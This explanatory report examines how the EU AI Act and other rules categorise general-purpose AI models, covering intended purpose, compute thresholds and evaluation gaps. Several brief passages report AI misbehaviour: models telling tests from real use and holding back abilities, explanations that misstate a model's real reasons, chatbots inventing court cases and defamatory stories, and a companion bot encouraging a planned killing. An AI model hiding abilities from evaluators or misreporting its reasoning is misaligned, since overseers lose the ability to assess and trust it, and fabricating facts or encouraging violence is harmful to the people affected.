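# Updating AI risk categories for general-purpose models and preparing for unforeseen risks

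## How AI risk categories and reviews work

An AI risk category is a group of AI systems or models that a law or company policy subjects to the same duties. Governments and AI developers use these categories to decide which products need close checking and which can go to market with little or none. The best-known scheme is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. EU legislators amended it in July 2026, before its main duties for high-risk systems had begun to apply.

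Risk-based regulation predates its use for AI. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how it became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers wanted to spend scarce resources on the worst hazards and burden the rest of industry less. Fry takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin five tasks that any such regulator faces: decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. In European meat inspection, the thing at risk is public health, and inspectors can look for salmonella. AI regulators have the same five tasks, but most of the harms that worry them have no equally specific sign to look for.

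### One task or many

A bank might use software that takes a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates, as a single number, how likely that person is to repay. This is a narrow system, meaning its developer built and tested it for one defined task. To check whether it works, a reviewer can take several thousand old loans that were not used to build it and compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. The reviewer can then repeat the comparison for women, or for people under thirty.

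A chat assistant is much harder to check because the same product can draft a complaint letter, find a bug in a program, explain a laboratory method and, if a loan officer pastes in an application, offer an opinion on the applicant. It runs on a general-purpose model. *Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's web copy of the Act's definitions as amended, defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

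The Act treats models and systems differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that over 100 experts helped guide, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The other software may include a filter that blocks harmful requests, so two companies can build products with quite different risks on the same model.

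The Act also distinguishes providers, which develop a model or system and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use it. A bank that buys an assistant for its staff is a deployer, while a firm that builds a loan-advice product on someone else's model is the provider of that product. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have no category of their own. The European Commission regards a typical agent as a system because it combines at least one general-purpose model with some form of interface.

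### Behaviour learned from examples

The assistant and most modern credit scorers are data-driven. In older software, a programmer writes the rules, and a reviewer can check the program against a specification, a document that sets out what it should do in each case. A machine-learning developer instead writes a training procedure that feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. For general-purpose models, Bengio and colleagues describe a first stage of training that runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples, followed by refinement based partly on human feedback.

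Nobody could write down what the finished model should do with every possible request, so reviewers have no complete specification to review against. They test samples of behaviour and infer the rest. The credit scorer's internal workings may be as opaque as the assistant's, but its job is narrow enough for a sample to cover reasonably well. Tests of an assistant cover only a small fraction of its uses, and even those results may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. They add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could prevent testers from detecting a dangerous ability.

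The Act's terms fit the scorer better than they fit a general-purpose product. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in instructions, marketing and technical documents. The scorer's performance can be measured this way, but it is hard to say what to measure for a product that its maker offers for nearly any use.

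### The parts of a category and the kinds of review

A risk category has a thing that it classifies, a trigger (the fact that puts the thing into the category) and duties that follow. In the credit scorer's case, the Act classifies an AI system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, a copy of the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The trigger is therefore the system's intended purpose, which works less well for a product with no single use.

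*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out duties that include a risk management system, quality criteria for data, technical documentation and logging. According to the guide, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, evaluates personal aspects such as their economic situation by automated means. A credit scorer does this, so it remains high-risk.

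Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements of its category. According to Fry, the provider then registers the system in an EU database, signs a declaration and may sell it, but must repeat the process from the start if the system later changes substantially.

Once a system is in use, its provider carries out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and examining experience with the system to see whether it needs correcting. Providers must also report serious incidents. The term covers deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

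Both of these reviews take the categories as given, while the third kind examines the scheme itself and may find that a category is missing, too wide or out of date. Article 112 of the Act assigns this review to the Commission. FPF's *EU AI Act* (2024), a timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists a first set of evaluations in 2028, four years after entry into force, and most of them repeat every four years. EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which carries the Act as first published, gives a further review date of 2 August 2029. The first revision, the amendment of July 2026, came before either date.

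### The AI Act's four levels and its separate track

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview shows the four risk levels as a pyramid. Practices at the top level, unacceptable risk, are banned. The Commission counts nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since the 2026 amendment, generating sexual images of people without their consent.

The next category is high risk, which a system can enter in two ways. It can be a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a surgical robot, or a safety component of one. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Limited-risk systems, such as those that generate synthetic images or text,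 carry transparency duties. All other systems are minimal risk and carry no duties under the scheme. The Commission says most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

General-purpose models are not part of the pyramid. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and the Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) added one during negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing with updates to October 2026, says that the law regulates systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, and those whose models carry systemic risk have more. The Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with equivalent impact. The threshold therefore changes as the most advanced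 models improve, although in practice the first classification depends largely on the amount of computation used in training. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" differently, to mean the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs.

The scheme therefore covers a chat assistant twice, once for its model and once for the finished product. Where the same company makes both, the Commission's AI Office supervises the product under the amended Act, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and regulated products.

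The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the grace period for older models, which comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the 2030 deadline, which comes from the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
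| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement, including for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; transparency deadline for generators of synthetic content already on the market before August 2026 |
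| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025; each member state should have a supervised test environment (a "regulatory sandbox") |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

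The rules are taking effect in an odd order. Credit scoring is a standard example of a high-risk use, but as of December 2026 none of the high-risk duties apply to credit-scoring systems, while providers of new general-purpose models have had duties for sixteen months. A credit-scoring system that a bank puts into service before December 2027 will stay outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes its design.

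In the amending regulation, legislators blame the delay on late technical standards and on national authorities that were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one published in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which does not carry the same presumption. Because of the delay, nobody has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so there is no evidence of how they work in practice.

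### Risks with and without a name

An anticipated risk is a kind of harm that a scheme names in advance, even if its likelihood is unknown. For example, nobody can tell beforehand whether a given bank's credit-scoring system will be biased against applicants from one ethnic group, but the Act has a category for credit-scoring systems and requires their providers to check for that bias.

An unanticipated risk is a kind of harm for which the scheme has no category, test or planned response when it appears. The nearest example in the Act's short history is the "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. The European Union regulation of 2026 justifies the new ban by citing developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such systems. The example is imperfect because sexual deepfakes existed well before 2024, and the original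 Act already defined deepfakes and set transparency duties for them. But an "AI-generated" label does little for the person in the picture. The scheme lacked a response that fitted the harm, and in that sense the law can fail to anticipate a risk that the public already knows about.

Fry doubts that "risk" is the right word for much of this. The Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. Fry argues that for some AI systems neither the harms nor their probabilities are known, and that the Act's risk levels assume a calculation nobody has shown. The criticism about numbers is fair, since Annex III lists uses without giving probabilities. It is less persuasive as an argument against listing uses, because a legislator can judge a wrongly refused loan serious enough to require testing without knowing how often it will happen. The objection is strongest for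 general-purpose models, where the list of possible harms is incomplete.

### Acting too early or too late

If harms become visible only in use, it is hard to decide when to make rules. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston, gave the classic statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

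Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policy makers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. Collingridge worried about technology becoming entrenched, but Bengio and colleagues also worry about early rules becoming entrenched, so that a poor category is hard to remove once companies and regulators have organised themselves around it.

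Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, complexity would double seven times, growing more than a hundredfold, in the four years between the Act's publication in July 2024 and its full application in August 2028. The July 2026 amendment shows signs of legislators acting both too early and too late. It postponed duties they had written before the standards for them existed, and it banned a practice whose tools were already in wide use.

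## Testing whether existing categories fit a general-purpose system

A regulator can put a chat assistant into a category written for credit scorers, and the paperwork may even look complete. To find out whether the category still does its job, an assessor can run four tests:

1. Can the assessor place the system by what it does, or only by what its provider writes about it?
2. Do systems that pose equal risk land in the same category?
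3. Can anyone carry out the duties that come with the category?
4. Do harms occur that no category covers?

A scheme can pass some of these tests and fail others, and different failures need different repairs. If equal risks fall into different categories, legislators can redraw a boundary. That doesn't help when nobody can carry out a duty, because it only changes who is subject to the duty.

### Why the trigger is purpose

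The AI Act's high-risk category depends on intended purpose because its drafters borrowed from product safety law, where purpose decides what counts as a safe product. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. Manufacturers must meet one European standard if they sell the fabric for roads and another if they sell it for dams. Consumer law works similarly. A French court once cancelled the sale of a pony six months after the sale because the animal was two centimetres too tall for the competitions it was meant to enter, a difference that would not have mattered in most pony sales.

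In the drafts of the Act that Boine and Rolnick studied, a system's purpose also determined what the provider had to test, how accurate the system had to be and how long to keep its logs. A tool for immigration cases might need to be far more accurate than an app that recognises songs. These rules assume that someone decides what a system is for before building it, whereas general-purpose models are built first and put to specific uses later. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act, with no particular use in mind. In November 2021 the Council proposed an amendment under which such systems had no intended purpose in the Act's sense, which was accurate but left open how to classify them. The problem remained after the negotiations ended. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*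 that there is no basis for assigning a product with no specific purpose to one risk category rather than another.

### Placing a system by what it does

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) propose judging a system's intended purpose by everything the provider publishes or signs: instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as useful for nearly anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system would be high-risk. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do.

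Suppose a company markets a chat assistant to businesses for any office task. Its website shows a personnel manager asking the assistant to shortlist job applicants, but its terms of service forbid use in hiring, which is one of the uses listed in Annex III. Under the draft, the assistant is still high-risk, because a disclaimer is not enough when the provider's own examples promote the use.

The company then consults a lawyer and removes the hiring example, advertises the assistant for drafting, coding and translation, and writes the same specific exclusions for hiring and every other Annex III use into the manual, contracts, usage policy and technical documents. On a plain reading of the draft, the assistant is no longer high-risk, even though the model has not changed. A manager who pastes in forty applications will get the same shortlist as before, with the same mistakes, unless the company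 has also made the assistant refuse such requests. The draft's paragraph on general-purpose systems covers how providers describe limits on use, but does not require them to build those limits into the software.

An assessor can run this comparison on a real product by keeping the model fixed, rewriting the documents and seeing whether the category changes. The assessor can also keep the documents fixed and substitute a more capable model. Under the draft, rewriting the documents can change the category, while a more capable model matters only to the extent that it makes more uses foreseeable. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission calls the presence of a listed use in the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" for Annex III, so a system without one cannot be high-risk by that route. The provider makes the assessment before the product goes on sale, so records of how customers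 later use it play no part. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the category.

The assistant therefore fails the first test, but less completely than it seems. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks this presumption may be hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, and a company that consistently excludes all these uses gives up customers. Under Article 25 of the Act, the provider's obligations can also pass to a customer who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. In the example, that could be the employer with the forty applications.

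Assessors can also measure function directly by giving a system tasks from a regulated field and comparing its answers with the regulator's criteria. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter did this for American medical device law in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (2025). They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 clinical scenarios, with prompts based on the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which decision support counts as a medical device. Both models readily produced device-like advice, although the agency had authorised no language model for that use. The two models are now old, and this kind of experiment shows what a model will do when asked but doesn't measure how often doctors or patients ask. Still, it lets assessors classify a system using its answers as well as the provider's documents.

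As of early December 2026, the guidelines still seem to be a draft. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its AI Act service desk, the consultation was open until 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that redrafts its documents now would therefore be relying on a rule that the Commission may still change and the Court may interpret differently.

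### Systems made of several parts

A provider might also try to avoid the category by splitting its product into parts. Suppose a recruitment product consists of three programs. The first turns CVs into a standard table, the second summarises each candidate, and the third ranks them. The first program might qualify for an exemption if a company sold it alone, because turning unstructured data into structured data is a standard example of a narrow procedural task.

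The European Commission's draft does not allow this split. It treats several systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and the parts then lose their exemptions. A component that does procedural or preparatory work stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape or feed the outputs on which the decision rests. The table-making program feeds the ranking, so it is not exempt.

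The same rule extends to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. However, a later paragraph appears to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system, whatever the purpose, and cites as support a paragraph on a different subject. Still, this part of the draft comes closest to classifying by function, because the assessor has to look at how the components work together and what they influence.

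It works best for a pipeline that someone designed, but a general office agent chooses its tools as it works. The agent might read a mailbox, score the applicants it finds there and draft the rejections, a combination nobody configured in advance. Whether that combination serves an "intended" purpose would probably depend, again, on how broadly the provider had described the agent.

### Equal risks in different categories

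For the second test, the assessor looks for pairs of systems that do much the same thing to the same people but carry different labels. The office assistant before and after its redrafting is one such pair, and the draft guidelines contain others. A system that scores a shop owner for a personal loan is high-risk, but one that scores the same owner as backer of a loan to the owner's company is not, because the European Commission regards the company as the primary beneficiary of the credit. A wrong score could hurt the owner about as much in either case. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so its system falls outside the law-enforcement category, while the system of a firm doing police work under delegation may fall inside it.

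Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes such mismatches to the form of Annex III, a closed list of typical cases that legislators drew up in advance. Nobody assesses the risk of the particular system. The list therefore covers some fairly harmless tools used in listed areas, such as software that finds duplicate records or improves the language of a text, and their providers must document a case for exemption. A robot that talks with elderly people in care, or an app that gives workout and nutrition advice, falls outside the high-risk category if it does not count as a medical device, even though it may affect people's physical and mental health.

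Ebers also finds little evidence behind the choice of areas. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations for its original proposal and acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then added uses with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, supported the research, and the complaints about over-regulation suit its members. The criticism of the list's form is more credible because Ebers also complains about under-regulation, which does not serve their interests.

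The draft guidelines support Ebers on one point. A listed system that does not profile people can be exempted from the category if it meets any one of the four conditions, even if certain risks remain. There is no separate assessment of how much risk it poses.

It is less clear what should replace the list. If the category depended on a judgement of each system's risk, the Act's procedures would usually leave that judgement to the provider, before the product went on sale, and the provider has an incentive to find the risk low. With the current list, a small firm that sells exam-marking software can find its product in Annex III and know that the classification is the same in every member state. The Commission defends the closed list on similar grounds, arguing that it spares most systems in the eight areas from the duties, applies uniformly and changes only by a formal procedure.

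Ebers does not want to abandon risk categories either, and credits them with setting clear priorities and directing scarce resources to the worst risks. Ebers proposes that the Commission use its existing powers to issue guidelines and amend the list by delegated act, relying on evidence and weighing a system's benefits against its harms. That seems better than classifying systems case by case, because a list that people can read is worth a few odd boundaries. The boundary for the office assistant is harder to defend, because the provider chooses which side its system falls on and can change that choice later.

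### Whether anyone can carry out the duties

To run the third test, the assessor takes the duties one at a time and asks who would do the work, with what data, and what result would count as a failure. These questions all have answers for a bank's credit scorer, but for a general-purpose product it is hard to say even who would do the work.

A good argument for attaching duties to purpose is that they then fall on someone close to the harm. An employer knows who applies for its jobs, what the work requires and what happens to the people it turns down. The developer of the underlying model knows none of this. Boine and Rolnick agree about the developer. The high-risk duties in the drafts they examined included identifying foreseeable risks from the design stage, reaching an accuracy suited to the use, and training on data with the right statistical properties for the people concerned. A model's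 developer cannot do these things for uses it has not thought of, and there are too many possible uses to cover them all.

Boine and Rolnick doubt that the user can comply either. An organisation using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose would need access to the training data, to check whether it represented the people affected. It would also need enough information about the model to write the technical documentation, and in most cases it would have to retrain the model on its own task. Many of these organisations are schools, emergency services and local authorities. Boine and Rolnick expect users to ignore the law, avoid general-purpose systems for high-risk work, or take on the burden of complying, though they think the last is unlikely for bodies with so few resources.

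They wrote in 2023, before negotiators had settled the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, so the details have changed. The difficulty remains, because compliance with the high-risk requirements still depends on the intended purpose. Moving the provider's duties to the employer with the forty applications places those duties close to where the harm occurs, but the employer may be unable to carry them out.

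Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that money and access would not solve everything. They study policing in the United Kingdom, where the official guidance is for forces to check AI tools for accuracy, bias, explainability and accountability. They claim that each of these checks worked because the tool had one narrow task, and that people who built such tools did much of the safety work in the course of building them.

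A developer building a tool to estimate whether a person will reoffend has to define reoffending, collect past cases with known outcomes and train the model to reduce its errors on them, so the error rate is available from the start. A general-purpose model that summarises a safeguarding referral, a report that a child or vulnerable adult may be at risk, has no such rate, because the same file has countless acceptable summaries. A bad summary can contain no errors but omit the fact that mattered. Relins and Birks point to a 2025 experiment by Rein on program code, which ought to be the easiest output to check, in which code that passed automatic tests was frequently unfit for use.

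The check for bias depends on the check for accuracy. Once analysts have an error rate, they can break it down by ethnicity or sex and, if the groups differ, adjust the training data. Prose summaries have no error rate to break down, so somebody has to read them closely to notice if a model describes one group's behaviour as aggressive and another's as distressed. Asking the model about its prejudices can also miss bias. Relins and Birks cite work by Bai and colleagues in which models that passed such direct tests still associated race with criminality when the researchers measured the association indirectly.

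An analyst can explain a risk score by varying one input at a time, such as age or number of arrests, and seeing how far the score moves. A chat assistant will give a usually fluent and plausible explanation of its answer on request. But according to research by Turpin and colleagues that Relins and Birks discuss, the reasons a model gives often don't reflect the factors that determined its answer. An officer who reads the explanation cannot tell whether it describes those factors.

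Accountability also depended on the tool's output being narrow. An officer given a score adds what the tool could not know, makes the decision and answers for it. A finished analysis leaves the officer much less to add, and finding an error in it means working through the file, which is the labour the assistant was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore regard human review of such work as incoherent, since a force cannot fully have both the saved time and a meaningful check. They are equally doubtful about expert evaluation before deployment, because experts have no agreed criteria or methods to apply.

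Relins and Birks make four recommendations. Guidance should distinguish narrow from general-purpose AI and specify which provisions apply to each. Police forces should prefer a narrow tool wherever one would do the job and they can build it. They should pause operational use of general-purpose models until there are evaluation methods and findings for particular policing tasks. An independent body should produce that evidence and have the power to decide which uses may go ahead and to suspend them when a model changes. Relins and Birks recommend the pause mainly because, without such methods, a force cannot know what it is deploying. They also argue, much as Collingridge did, that a technology is hard to withdraw once staff depend on it and ministers have promised savings from it.

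Relins and Birks's analysis is convincing for open-ended writing, but less so when they extend it to every product built on a general-purpose model, however narrow its task. A force that wants an assistant only to sort referrals into urgent and not urgent could take a thousand closed cases, compare the sorting with what later happened, and calculate error rates by ethnicity, much as a bank does with old loans. The results would hold for only one version of the model, as Relins and Birks would insist, but they would still be usable. Officers could also read one file in twenty in full and compare it with the summary to estimate how often summaries mislead, although they could still miss a rare and disastrous omission. So whether anyone can carry out the duties depends a good deal on whether the deployer is willing to limit the assistant to a fixed task, because a force that lets officers use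 it for whatever comes up gives up most of the means of checking it.

### Harms outside every category

In the last test, the assessor collects reports of harm and asks, for each one, which category the system was in and whether any duty attached to that category would have made the harm less likely. Boine and Rolnick's examples from the early years of chatbots are still useful for this. Lawyers used GPT-4 to help write a brief and submitted court decisions that it had invented. ChatGPT produced a false story that an American radio host had embezzled money. Replika, a companion chatbot, encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen of England in 2021.

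None of these was a listed use in the 2021 proposal. The legal brief comes closest, since the proposal covered systems that help judges research and apply the law, but not systems that help lawyers. Boine and Rolnick think the gaps follow from the assumptions that harm depends on a sensitive setting, falls on individuals, and comes from faulty data. They list eight kinds of harm from general-purpose systems, including libel, harmful advice, deepfakes and malware. They conclude that strict rules on training data might help with only one, bias, and probably not enough.

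An incident that fits no existing category does not always justify a new one. Defamation law already gives the radio host a remedy, and courts can discipline lawyers who cite cases that do not exist. The assessor should therefore record what other law applies before reporting a gap. This leaves a shorter list of harms that nobody has a duty to prevent and for which the victim has no practical remedy. The European Commission notes in the draft guidelines that the Act provides for a yearly review of Annex III. That review is the natural place to report these harms.

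Counting incidents will also miss harm that builds up from uses too minor to report. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that looks like a clerical convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. If every officer in a force drafts reports with the same assistant, whatever it tends to emphasize or omit will affect the force's records and the decisions based on them. Drafting any one of those reports would not appear on a list of high-risk uses. To find this kind of harm, an assessor has to trace how the assistant's text is used in later decisions.

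## Choosing what puts a model or system into a category

A company can quickly rewrite its chat assistant's stated purpose, so lawmakers have looked for criteria that are harder to change: the computation used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, its number of users, the size of the company behind it, or a regulator's decision about that model. These are all proxies for the harm a model could do, which nobody can measure directly, so each one covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones.

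| Trigger | Who can measure it, and when | How a developer can avoid it | Harmless models it catches | Dangerous models it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, before training starts; outsiders can check it roughly | Train more efficiently, or use methods outside the official count | Large models that newer ones have overtaken | Efficiently trained or small specialised models |
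| Measured capability | The developer or outside testers, once a model exists | Hold back in tests | Able models with good safeguards | Models whose abilities the testers failed to bring out |
| Number of users | The provider, after release | Offer the model for download, or sell it through other firms | Popular models with modest abilities | Models that a few people misuse badly |
| Developer size | Accountants, once a year | Split the company, unless the law counts affiliates | Weak models from rich companies | Strong models from small laboratories |
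| Designation | A regulator, whenever it has enough evidence | Withhold information, or go to court | Few, if the evidence is good | Models the regulator has not examined |

### Counting the operations

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were all above this threshold in July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

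A developer can estimate the figure from two numbers in the training plan:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of active parameters (the weights that take part in processing each piece of text) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is there because each active parameter costs about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the error. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

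*C* ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

US state laws such as California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set their training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which is higher than the EU's. The EU would presume that a model between the two thresholds carries systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

Engineers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of time they do useful work and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would finish training the 200-billion-parameter model in about 52 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods for 23 models and found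 that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It recommends that providers report both estimates and use their geometric mean. An error of that size would not move the 200-billion-parameter model across either threshold, because the estimate would still fall between 1.3 and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The main advantage of compute is that it is known early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, and Erben and colleagues think a developer normally knows this one to three weeks before the main training run begins. At that stage there is no model to test and no users to count. Outsiders can also check the figure against cloud companies' data on their customers' workloads, although regulators may need new legal powers to obtain that data. There is also reason to question the declared figure if a model performs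 much better than that amount of compute would suggest.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for each good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training step would therefore miss more than 99 per cent of the operations. The same problem now arises outside games, because language models increasingly learn from their own attempts too.

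Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material dependent on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search would count, but the computation used to generate a reusable dataset would not. A developer could therefore use a large model to write millions of worked solutions, train a smaller model on them, and declare only the computation used to train the smaller model. Erben and colleagues concede that any definition will encourage designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

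### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the efficiency of AI algorithms rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to produce today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two. If efficiency had risen sixfold every year since EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a developer could now use about 5 × 10²² FLOP to produce an ability that took 10²⁵ then. That is below even the threshold for general-purpose models. Assuming a constant rate for three years is a strong assumption, but even a threefold yearly gain would have cut the compute required by a factor of 27.

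How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want to catch every model with a given ability, they have to keep lowering it. If they only want to catch the leading models, they may have to raise it, because developers have tended to use efficiency gains for larger training runs. Erben and colleagues prefer to catch only the leading models and would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced. In 2025 they advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the lower figure would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and more of them than officials could evaluate. They also wanted the threshold reviewed twice a year.

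That advice looks worse since Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the success of its own attempts, so there is no large uncounted stage that would put these models above 10²⁶.

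Under California's SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ is a frontier developer, and it must also publish a safety framework if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Anthropic probably still qualifies, because the word "most" allows for its largest models having exceeded the threshold, as one reply to backslashN's post guesses they did. But whether a company must publish a report when it releases a new model depends on that model's own compute. A company can therefore be fully subject to the law without having to report on some of its most capable models, and a rival that kept every model just below 10²⁶ would not be covered at all.

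Anthropic considers the line of 10²⁶ FLOPs too high. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this line can miss capable models when used alone. He also says that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a line of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. It expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

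David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories, since leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because most of its 2026 models must have used less than 10²⁶ operations and may not exceed 10²⁵ at all. The concern about smaller developers is stronger, because a well-funded start-up can afford to train a model that reaches the threshold. On chips like those in the earlier example, 10²⁵ operations take about seven million chip-hours, or roughly $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, and the cost of reaching a fixed threshold will fall as chips improve.

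### Abilities that arrive after training

Even an exact count of training compute is a poor guide to what other people will later add to a model. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call improvements in ability that do not come from a better underlying model "non-model gains" and distinguish three main sources of them.

Inference gains come from spending more computation each time the model answers. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and combine the best parts. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a technique brought Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The extra computation doesn't add to the developer's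 total for training, since the user pays for it.

The software around a model, often called scaffolding, can make the whole system more capable. It can give the model tools, break a job into steps, check the results and have the model try again. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A scaffold costs little compared with a training run, and once someone publishes the design, anyone with access to a suitable model can copy it.

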